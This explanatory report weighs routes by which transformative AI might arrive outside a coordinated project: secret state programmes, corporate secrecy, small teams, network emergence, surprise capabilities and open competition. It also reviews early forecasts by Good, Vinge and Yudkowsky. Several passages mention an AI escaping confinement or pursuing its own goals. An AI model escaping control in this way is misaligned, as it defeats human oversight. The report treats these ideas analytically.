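# How transformative AI could arrive outside a single coordinated project, and how plausible each route is

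## What a coordinated project is, and how AI could arrive without one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much early writing, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, described one careful project building such a system on purpose. Transformative AI could also arrive by other routes: a secret government programme, a company's undisclosed work, a small group with few resources, a network of machines that nobody designed as a whole, a training run that yields more than its builders planned, or uncoordinated competition between firms. The routes differ in likelihood and in whether outsiders would notice in time to respond.

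The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from a definition adopted in 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) restates the definition and concedes that most people who encounter it misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a harder problem. Even if AI systems outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition also depends on a system's effects, which can be observed only after they happen. This matters most for the hidden routes, because a system that its owner keeps secret and unused has not changed anything yet. The practical question is therefore whether someone has a system that could bring about such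 a change.

A coordinated project is a single, openly acknowledged effort by one body, or by several under a shared agreement, to build advanced AI deliberately and with agreed precautions. One laboratory could run such a project, or a group of governments could run it under a treaty, as some have proposed.

Nothing in late 2026 fits that description. Several companies compete to build the most capable models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that date, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) also lists a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Commentators disagree about who leads. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) and Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) both describe a race between Anthropic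 and OpenAI, but Pejic thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", able to raise money only at a falling valuation. Governments are customers and regulators. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an insider describes AI as already deep inside the American and Chinese military and intelligence services. The White House was planning in August to vet frontier models before wide release, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), which found no formal agreement to slow down at that time. The US government may also become a part-owner, as OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5% stake, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. By early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

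### How a frontier model comes about

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time, and lawmakers have begun to define that frontier by compute. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. Chips in those numbers cost a great deal, use a lot of power and fill buildings, which limits who can try to train a frontier model and who can hide the attempt.

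Training produces a model's weights, numbers that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. So a group that could never afford to train the model may still get it by stealing the weights or, if the model is open-weight, by downloading them.

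A developer can profit from a model without releasing it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, when a tool exists but does not yet do any work. An internally deployed system performs tasks and generates value, but only inside the organisation that made it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist there first, and think some may never be released.

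The most valuable internal task may be AI research. In an intelligence explosion, AI capability rises rapidly because each model helps build a better one, which helps more with the next, and each step takes less time than the last. If this happened inside one organisation, its lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Much of the worry about the hidden routes depends on these two ideas, because a rival that finds out late can still catch up if progress stays gradual.

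### Three questions that separate the routes

A route to transformative AI can fall short of the definition of a coordinated project in several ways, which suggest three questions to ask about any route. Is the work coordinated, meaning that the people doing it have an agreement with one another? Is it visible to outsiders? Did anyone intend the result?

| Route | Coordinated? | Visible? | Result intended? |
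|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret government programme | Only within one state | No | Yes |
| Secrecy inside a company | Only within one firm | Products yes, best models no | Yes |
| Small group with few resources | Only within the group | Barely | Yes, though perhaps not its scale |
| Unplanned emergence from networks | No | The parts, but not the whole | No |
| Unplanned capability in training | The training run, yes | Only once someone tests for it | No |
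| Open competition | Within each firm, not between firms | Mostly | The models yes, the overall outcome no |

Several routes only partly count as uncoordinated, for different reasons. A covert programme is a state effort to build advanced AI whose existence or true purpose the state hides from other states and the public. It may be as disciplined internally as any open project, but it has no agreement with anyone else, and outsiders cannot check its precautions. A company that hides its best model is in much the same position, except that outsiders can learn something from its products and published research. A small group may go unnoticed without trying to hide, because few people are watching.

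Both unplanned routes involve emergence, in which a whole system has a property that its builders did not put into any part. A network of machines may form without anyone setting out to build the whole, while a developer who deliberately trains a model may get an ability it did not plan. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as hard to predict even with full information about how the training works. If that is right, openness offers less protection on the training route than on the others, because an inspector with complete access to the run could still fail to predict the new ability.

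The routes also overlap. For example, a company in open competition may keep its strongest model internal for months, the model may turn out to have an ability that nobody planned, and a government may then take over the work and classify it. This one arrival could count under four routes, so adding up the routes' probabilities would count it more than once.

### Two published classifications

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by when and why they became dangerous. This can happen before or after deployment, and the taxonomy lists four causes for each stage. Someone may make the system dangerous on purpose, someone may make a mistake (such as a design error found too late), something in the environment may interfere (such as a cosmic ray that flips a crucial bit), or the system may change itself (such as by improving its own design until it pursues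 its own goals). Yampolskiy considers deliberate malice the most serious cause because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault.

The first version of *The AI risk repository* (2024) used Yampolskiy's grid as its starting point because the grid was simple, comprehensive and much cited. The 2026 version, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, classifies 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks by the entity that causes them, intent and timing.

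Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, think the grid has a gap. It presumes that the creators of an AI share one intention, and where several systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no such intention to find. They sort by accountability instead, with a series of yes-or-no questions about any AI technology that harms society on a large scale:

- Is some unified group primarily accountable for it? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
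- Did its creators expect a major impact? If not, it was bigger than expected, as with a leak from a laboratory or a research prototype that someone put to a new use.
- Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was worse than expected.
- Did they intend harm? If not, they were wilfully indifferent.
- Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

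The method comes from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers make the branches at every step cover all possibilities, so the end points cover them too. Open competition and unplanned networks fit the first type well, and an unplanned capability in training fits the second.

Neither scheme distinguishes secret projects from public ones. Yampolskiy's grid puts a covert weapons programme and a public one in the same cell if both make a dangerous system on purpose, and the questions in *TASRA* lead both to the same type. A later classification, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that *TASRA* also omits whether people take part in causing the catastrophe, and how many. Yampolskiy's grid and *TASRA* both classify harms, so a secret programme that ended well would not appear in either. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European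 think tank CFG, comes closer to addressing coordination. Its two main variables are whether one dominant actor or several competitors lead development, and how fast AI progresses.

A drawback of the three questions is that they do not explain why harm would follow. Critch and Russell propose a fair test for any such classification, which is that it must reveal new risks or point to helpful measures. Sorting every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be complete but useless. I think asking about visibility passes the test because the remedies differ, since inspectors can look for a hidden data centre but not for an intention that nobody has.

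### How to judge whether a route is plausible

For any route to deliver transformative AI, four things have to go right. Someone must want to take it, have the means, succeed, and do so before others or unnoticed. On the unplanned routes nobody needs to want the result, but someone must still want to run the training or connect the machines for some other reason. The chance of the whole is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

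P(route) = P(want) × P(means, given want) × P(success, given both) × P(first or unnoticed, given all three)

To use invented numbers, multiplying four probabilities of 50% gives 6.25%, so a route can be unlikely overall even if each step has an even chance. But there are several routes. If five independent routes each had a 6.25% chance, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.9375^5, or about 72%, leaving about a 28% chance that at least one occurs. Someone who dismissed each route separately could therefore underestimate the chance that any of them occurs.

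The product is exact if each 50% is the chance of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the conditions' individual chances is safe only if the conditions are independent, which they rarely are. A state that badly wants the system will probably pay for it, and a well-funded effort is more likely to succeed. If the first factor stays at 50% and each later one rises to 80%, the product is 26%. Dependence can also lower the product. The effort most likely to succeed employs the most people and uses the most chips, so it is the hardest to hide. If the last factor falls to 10% and the other three stay at 50%, the product is little more than 1%. If we know only that each condition has a 50% chance on its own, the chance of all four together could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

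Routes also depend on one another, and the 28% figure holds only if they don't. Suppose that all five need the same cheap new training method, that the method has a 25% chance of existing, and that, if it exists, each route independently has a 25% chance of working. Each route still has a 6.25% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 28% to 19%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. If instead the first success prevented all the others, the chance of a success would be the sum of the five chances, or 31%.

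The choice of steps affects an estimate as much as the probabilities assigned to them. Eight conditions at 50% each give 0.4%, so someone can get a low figure by splitting a route into more conditions, or a high one by splitting the field into more routes. An estimate also needs a time frame, since a 6% chance within five years is a different claim from a 6% chance within fifty.

### What a number without a derivation is worth

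A post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where people often debate AI risk, shows what happens without these steps. Blindfayth (2025), in *Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment*, lists six ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in secret. The moderators rejected the post as probably the work of a language model, so it has no standing as expert opinion. It is still a useful specimen, because it attaches a percentage to each route:

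| Undisclosed route | Probability in the post | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning private developer | 5–10% | Next five years |
| State that keeps AGI as a security asset | 20–25% | None |
| Company that keeps AGI internal | 35–40% | None |
| Unknown private network | 10–15% | None |
| Covert weapon | 15–20% | None |
| Rogue emergence without human planning | About 5% | "Near term" |

The figures add up to between 90% and 115%. If they are shares of a single event, the arrival of a hidden AGI by any route, they should total 100%, and the list doesn't show how likely that event is. If they are separate chances over the same period, and the routes are independent, they imply a 64% to 74% chance that at least one hidden AGI arrives, a startling claim that Blindfayth never makes. The categories also overlap, since a state could hold the same system as both a security asset and a weapon.

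In the post, states get 20–25% because they already run secret AI programmes, and companies get the highest figure because corporate secrecy is normal and legal. These reasons concern whether an organisation would and could hide its work, not whether it would succeed in building AGI, which is the harder condition.

Readers also cannot update the numbers. The post appeared on 15 August 2025 and relies on the claim that almost nobody has to disclose what they train. On 29 September, California's Senate Bill 53 became law. Kwon and Casper list quarterly summaries of internal use among its requirements, though they also find that the law provides no independent way to check them. The post gives its 35–40% figure for companies without breaking it into steps. With those steps, a reader could lower the chance of going unnoticed, perhaps only slightly, and recalculate the total.

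The ranking is better supported than the percentages. Blindfayth would bet on a company being the first to hold a hidden AGI because a company needs only strong non-disclosure agreements and infrastructure that it controls, not secrecy between states. Others can check this reasoning against what companies and governments have managed to hide.

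## What early futurists wrote about these routes

By 2000, writers had described nearly every route in the table above, often predicting a date for it. Most of these writers were mathematicians, programmers or novelists, and none knew which technical method would work. People still use their reasoning in arguments about small teams, secrecy and competition, and enough time has passed to check many of their predicted dates.

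### A chain of better machines, and a network that wakes

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better ones, which would set off an intelligence explosion. He thought the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

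Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He assumed that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and several sections deal with memory, recall and meaning.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, even an endless series of redesigns finishes within 24 months. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, because improvements get harder to find, ten redesigns take almost 16 years. Good's premises fit both cases, but a rival that finds out late could probably catch up only in the slower one. The argument also applies no matter who builds the first ultraintelligent machine, and later writers applied it to ministries,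 companies and hobbyists.

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", nobody builds the AI. The world's telephone system, with its switches, computers, electronic libraries and tracking systems, reaches "criticality" and acquires a strange sort of consciousness. On 1 December 1975, every telephone in the world rings. The network then behaves like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* dates the story to 1961, while Sullivan (1997), in *Re: Singularity*, gives 1965.

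Criticality is a term from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction keeps itself going once enough material is close enough together. Applied to a network, it implies that enough connections between switches will produce thought, regardless of what each switch does. A short story can leave that assumption undefended, and this one is evidence only that people could imagine the route. Still, according to History of Information, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credits the story as an inspiration.

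### Vinge's four routes and his case against prevention

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the first well-known list of routes at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the published version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
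- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called the event the Singularity because it marks a point beyond which existing models of the world no longer apply. Only the first of his routes is an AI project in the usual sense. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since people already have the hardest parts. He also noticed that developers who improve networks and interfaces mostly do not recognise what they are contributing to. Unlike Clarke, he counted the users as part of the intelligence that emerges from the network.

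Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady growth of computing power, which the first three routes all depend on, but acknowledged that the starting point was uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most thought parity was ten to forty years away. Others thought the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion, because a single neuron might do far more computing than generally believed. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a factor of a thousand would take about 15 years to close, until 2007, and a factor of ten billion about 50 years, until 2042, well after Vinge's window. He accepted that with a gap that large the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off before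 machines could automate their own design.

Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so machines would become self-aware only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He thought this would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to those who caused it. He imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. This is an early description of what this report calls an unplanned capability in training, although Vinge gave no mechanism.

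The essay's most influential claim is that nobody can prevent the Singularity if it is technically possible. Vinge argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He argued similarly that rules built into a machine, if strict enough to be effective, would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He also did not expect confinement to work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers could spend a year planning its escape in about 32 seconds of their time.

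The argument that prevention would fail is strong when one country stops alone, but weaker when all governments want a ban, which is the situation Vinge described. A government that fears the machine, whoever owns it, gains little by building it first and keeps working only because it suspects another government of cheating. Whether prevention fails therefore depends on how well governments can check on one another, which Vinge does not address in his case for inevitability. He also assumes that someone else will always have the means to continue. By 1995, in a *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he was describing technology as nearly out of control and human intervention as a "weaker and weaker constraint".

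### Yudkowsky's plan for a deliberate project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, shared Vinge's expectation and wrote a plan to bring the event about. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described his timeline as "interventionist", meaning that he wanted to change the future rather than predict it. His method was to build a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005.

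Yudkowsky expected the last steps to be fast. He thought a self-modifying program was unlikely to stop at human-level intelligence, even if evolution had paused near there. He argued that people are better programmers than Neanderthals would have been, so a program near the human level should be much better at improving itself than one slightly below it.

Yudkowsky's plan started from the view that a single project would be too slow, although it is remembered as a blueprint for one careful project. He thought a mind would need a huge amount of original design and programming, not just a few simple principles combined with a lot of hardware or knowledge. He expected a team working alone to use up its money on basic tools and a few simple algorithms, and he thought no realistic budget would cover the rest.

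Yudkowsky proposed making the core design open-source, so that volunteers could test and extend it as they had done with the Linux operating system. An industry of companies would then build on this core for their own profit and return improvements to the shared design. To attract those companies, he wanted AI to begin as a quiet tool that made software cheaper to write. He thought AI was naturally suited to source code, because people have no innate sense for it, and he noted that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. Each improvement in programming tools would also be a step towards a program that could understand and rewrite its own code.

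Yudkowsky proposed that a new charity, the Singularity Institute, coordinate the effort. He estimated that it could start with about $100,000, would need about $10 million for full development teams, and could complete the work with between $100 million and $1 billion. He turned down venture capital because investors would probably insist on a proprietary design, leaving the project with ten paid developers when it might otherwise have had one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

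### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared that molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, would lead to weapons able to destroy all human life. He expected powerful organisations to develop these weapons as fast as possible, keep others from getting them, and then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought even the prospect of such weapons might start a nuclear war.

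To work out how much time was left, he used what he called "current rate, no Singularity" dates. Each is his estimate of when a technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list had arrived to speed it up. For example, his dates for AI and for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, both assume that nobody has computers built with nanotechnology. The dates measure how far away each technology is today, not when it will actually arrive.

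He first gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with an even chance by 2012. After reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large new investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. At the current rate, nanotechnological weapons would arrive about ten years before the AI that he hoped would protect people from them. He thought this gap could be closed because money and programmers can speed up software development comparatively easily. He considered the thirty-year gap for uploading hopeless, so he put his effort into AI instead.

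This also shaped his view of rival projects. Yudkowsky judged an action by adding up the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability if the action is taken:

value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action × value of the future)

In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has a 20% chance of leading to war and a 45% chance of leading to the Singularity. If the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth −x and everything else is worth zero, the first action is worth 0.5 − 0.3x and the second 0.45 − 0.2x, so the second is better whenever x is greater than 0.5. Someone who thinks war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good should therefore choose the second action, accepting a lower chance of the Singularity in exchange for a lower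 chance of war.

Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic in practice, but he concluded from it that supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI projects, even if they believe an uploaded person would make a kinder superintelligence. A fight between the two camps would delay both and leave more time for war. With a deadline this close, he wrote, people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. This conclusion follows only if the deadline is real, because without one, slowing down to choose the safer route is much less dangerous.

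One of his planning rules, now familiar in arguments about competition, is to assume that at least one person in a large group will take the action you are worried about. If each of n people independently has a probability p of taking the action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.5%, the chance is about 5% for ten people and more than 99% for a thousand. The rule is therefore much less persuasive when ten people have the means than when thousands do. It is a poor guide to anything that requires a large data center, unless the few people who own one are unusually likely to take the action.

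### Governments, companies and accidents in the plan

Yudkowsky expected governments to interfere, but he thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought it more likely that hostile politicians would cut off public funding or require developers to disclose their work. He still advised the project to keep copies of its materials in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a ban came, the volunteers could continue anonymously, using encryption to hide who had written what. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet because it would have been too tempting a target for regulators and protesters.

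The open project had a covert version in reserve, and even the open version called for secrecy at the last step. Once the seed AI seemed ready, the institute would rent the best available supercomputer without drawing attention to the purpose. The plan allowed for a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement so that the AI would not have to rent one. Microscopic machines would then multiply unnoticed around the world, perhaps for a few hours, and the public would find out only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

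Yudkowsky's plan does not meet this report's definition of a coordinated project. Outsiders could have read the source code and even the staff salaries for years without getting any warning of the decisive run or any say in the precautions. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to control the design of the AI's goals, without interference from governments, voters or the institute's own board. Staff who disagreed with the board could leave with the code and start again elsewhere.

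He worried about companies mainly as patent owners. A firm might patent an algorithm that every artificial mind needs, and a US patent lasts 20 years, far beyond his deadline. He proposed a licence under which anyone who built on the shared design gave up the right to use patents against it. If that failed in court, developers overseas could write the disputed parts. He spent much less time on the possibility that a company would build the AI itself in secret.

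Yudkowsky did plan for accidents. At one stage of his plan, AIs on ordinary computers would exchange what they had learned through a shared store he called the Planetary AI Pool. He doubted that this would produce a superintelligence, because no part of the pool would be smarter than the best single machine in it, and he suspected that the easy improvements might run out within two days. But self-improving programs would be interacting all over the world, so he wanted basic safeguards on their goals from that point and nearly complete ones by the next version. Yudkowsky added a mechanism to Clarke's route and gave the route a low probability. His treatment is also more careful than Vinge's, because he identified what he thought a network would lack, the creativity to produce a new kind of design.

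### From an open industry to a private team

Yudkowsky abandoned much of this within about a year. According to a note at the top of the document, which he last changed in April 2001, most of it became obsolete after the Singularity Institute came into existence in July 2000. The institute no longer planned to work in the open. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. The old plan remained a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

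Yudkowsky changed his view mainly because a better understanding of seed AI suggested that the work might need fewer resources than he had thought. The institute had not built a seed AI, and the new estimate came from a revised design on paper, not from an experiment. On the strength of that revision, he went from describing a project for "the shoulders of a planet" to one for a small private group, a position he defended in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Estimates of the small-group route therefore depend heavily on beliefs about how difficult the remaining problem is, and those beliefs can change quickly when there are no results to test them against.

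### More builders and more routes after 2000

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the Singularity "the Spike", kept several possibilities open. His essay "Tearing Toward the Spike" mapped futures in which it never comes and several ways of reaching it, including Yudkowsky's proposal to go out and make it happen. *Excerpts from The Spike*, taken from his book on the subject, addresses the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that neurons exploit quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot copy. Broderick agreed with Vinge's reply that if these effects are physical, engineers can learn to use them, though it may take some extra decades. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but a delay of decades is a large concession for anyone who has published a predicted date.

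In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected advanced AI to emerge from many diverse efforts and to become part of society's infrastructure, and even of people's bodies. He found this reassuring because he thought AI so closely integrated with human life would reflect human values. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) lists Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff, in which the transition lasts for years and people may disagree about when it began and ended. Kurzweil's reassurance depends on the transition being slow, because many projects can spread the benefits of AI only if none of them gets so far ahead that the others stop mattering.

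Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who built experimental neural networks, was much gloomier. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that economic and military rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, would drive the construction of godlike machines, and that people would fight a catastrophic war over whether to build them. His reasoning resembles Vinge's, with governments as the competitors who cannot risk stopping. De Garis's argument explains why states would want such machines, but gives little reason to think that states would be better than companies at building them.

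In *Signs of the singularity*, published in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge (2008) revised his own list of routes. He kept AI, the amplification of human intelligence and biomedical improvement, and split the network route in two. In the Internet scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects does so. Clarke's story had combined a system whose intelligence comes largely from the people using it with one that needs no people at all, and Vinge's split separates them. The same essay describes a hard takeoff, in which one experiment by a research group succeeds and transforms the world within hours. In the passage quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge bases this partly on the rise of humans among the animals and partly on the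 speed of the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003. The worm shows how fast a finished program can copy itself, but it is much weaker evidence that a program can become more intelligent at the same speed.

By 2010 Vinge considered Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still held to his dates of 2005 to 2030 for the Singularity, which he thought was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He wrote that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on one of the routes, many without knowing it, and he considered the variety of routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen. But in 1993 he had written that three of his four routes depended on the same improvements in hardware, so having several routes adds less confidence than it would if they were independent.

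Few people asked specialists whether it mattered who built the AI. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel did when they surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked for the chance of a bad outcome if the first AI able to pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. Four respondents put the chance below 20% for all three builders, and four put it above 60% for all three. Only four gave the same figure for each builder, so most thought the builder made some difference, but they disagreed about which would be worst. Respondents also doubted that massive funding would help much, particularly if it went to only a few approaches, which counts against the idea that one large project would succeed sooner. Because the sample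 was small and made up of volunteers from a conference for enthusiasts, the disagreement is more informative than any average.

### How the forecasts compare with events

Several of the dates have now passed.

| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke's telephone network wakes (fiction) | 1 December 1975 | Did not happen |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By the end of 2000 | Did not happen |
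| Yudkowsky's target for seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky's even-odds date for nanotechnology at the current rate | 2010 or earlier | Nobody has built the machines he feared |
| Yudkowsky's date for AI at the current rate | 2020 | Late by at least six years |
| Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |

Some entries reflect worse on their authors than others. Clarke was writing fiction, and Yudkowsky offered 2010 as a deadline for action, warning that it was not the most likely date. Good considered his forecast only more likely than not, so its failure is weak evidence about his reasoning. Vinge's 25-year window has about four years left. Some later specialists were more cautious. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed a conference in Oxford in January 2011, and the 35 people who replied gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance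 of human-level machine intelligence.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast matters most because much of the rest of his plan depended on it. He feared that nanotechnology would arrive before AI and be deadlier, and this was his reason for hurrying, refusing to be picky and taking the final step quietly. The technology did not arrive anywhere near when he predicted. Anyone who defends racing to build AI because a worse danger is coming soon is making a similar argument, and needs good evidence of when that danger will arrive.

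Yudkowsky was also wrong about the method. Developers today get their most capable models by training them with enormous amounts of computation, not by writing the weights by hand. This is much closer to the approach he rejected, which combined a few fairly simple principles with a great deal of hardware and data, than to his carefully designed mind. Good was wrong too in expecting that designers would first need a theory of meaning and memory in the brain. Vinge, who based his dates on hardware, came closer. Yudkowsky did foresee part of this, since one stage of his timeline was "scalable software", programs that keep getting better as the hardware does. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

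He was partly right about the cost. He expected that renting hardware for the final run might cost a couple of million dollars. A training run at California's compute threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours on the chips described earlier. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $56 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. His upper budget of $1 billion would cover such a run, but the $10 million stage would not. The later idea of a private team with modest resources looks less plausible on this evidence, although a cheaper method could make it more plausible.

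The plan's first version and Kurzweil's book were largely right about who would do the work. Building advanced AI took an industry, and software development became one of its main commercial uses, as Yudkowsky had hoped. But his charity neither started nor steered that industry, and the leading American developers keep many of their best models proprietary. Open-weight models preserve some of the open-source idea, although outsiders usually take no part in the training. Yudkowsky's guess about regulation was also fair. California did not ban the research but did require developers to disclose some of what they do.

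Vinge's description of competition also fits the present market, in which several firms are racing and no agreement binds them. This does not show that prevention was impossible, since no group of governments has yet tried a verified ban and failed. Computer networks have not "woken up" in any sense that he or Clarke described. Vinge's Internet scenario has come true in a weaker sense, because people with good networks know and do more than people without them. That scenario is hard to test because Vinge never specified how effective the combination of people and networks would have to be.

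State-built machines are harder to assess. De Garis was right that the United States and China would become the main rivals, but companies have done most of the publicly known development. A successful covert programme would be missing from the public record, so this evidence cannot rule one out. Neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky explained where a state would find the people and computers for a secret AI project, or how it would hide them. Vinge treated governments as competitors that could not stop pursuing AI, and Yudkowsky treated them mostly as regulators to avoid and as builders of weapons.

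## How a secret government programme would work

Officials of a state that built advanced AI in secret would first conclude that AI decides military power. They would then gather chips, electricity, researchers and data, train a working system, and classify the result. They could do this in a new state laboratory or by taking over a company's work. A new laboratory would probably fail for lack of researchers and chips, since companies have most of both. A takeover would supply them, but thousands of employees, investors and customers would notice if a large AI company changed its purpose. The programme is therefore most likely to fail while the state is gathering these resources, because it is very hard to gather enough of them in secret.

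### From motive to classified result

The motive for a secret programme is easy to understand, since a government may fear falling behind a rival. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post about "unfriendly" AI, recounts a conversation between the philosopher David Chalmers and cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets and staff doubted that the American government would try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, gave much the same reason in October 2026. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

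Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AI automates prediction but leaves judgement about goals and values to people, so wars will still depend on human decisions. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Even if he is right, a state can start a secret programme because its officials wrongly believe AGI is near. On Lindsay's account, they might believe this because defence contractors and procurement offices gain from talk of a Chinese or Russian victory. A system far short of AGI could also be worth hiding if it were good at breaking into foreign networks.

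A government might want transformative AI without wanting to keep the project secret. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to copy the work, speed up their own or attack the data centre. But a government cannot deter rivals with a weapon they don't know about, and a secret laboratory cannot advertise for staff or sell its model to fund the next one. Secrecy makes most sense for officials who expect a decisive strategic advantage and think a lead of a few months will be enough.

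A state could get the hardware by ordering chips through a contractor or an ordinary supercomputing programme and claiming an innocent purpose for the data centre. Researchers are harder to recruit. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, says that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and treats this as a security problem. A programme that excluded all of them would lose many of the people it needed.

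Fear of leaks would narrow the choice further. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, intelligence agencies began to require two people to open sensitive files together, according to *Snowdenizing UFAI*. The post proposes that AI researchers pledge to expose unsafe projects, so that managers of a secret one could never fully trust their staff. That distrust would slow a covert programme. One commenter replied that the government would prefer to hire people who had not taken the pledge, which would leave the project with fewer employees who worried about safety and make it less careful.

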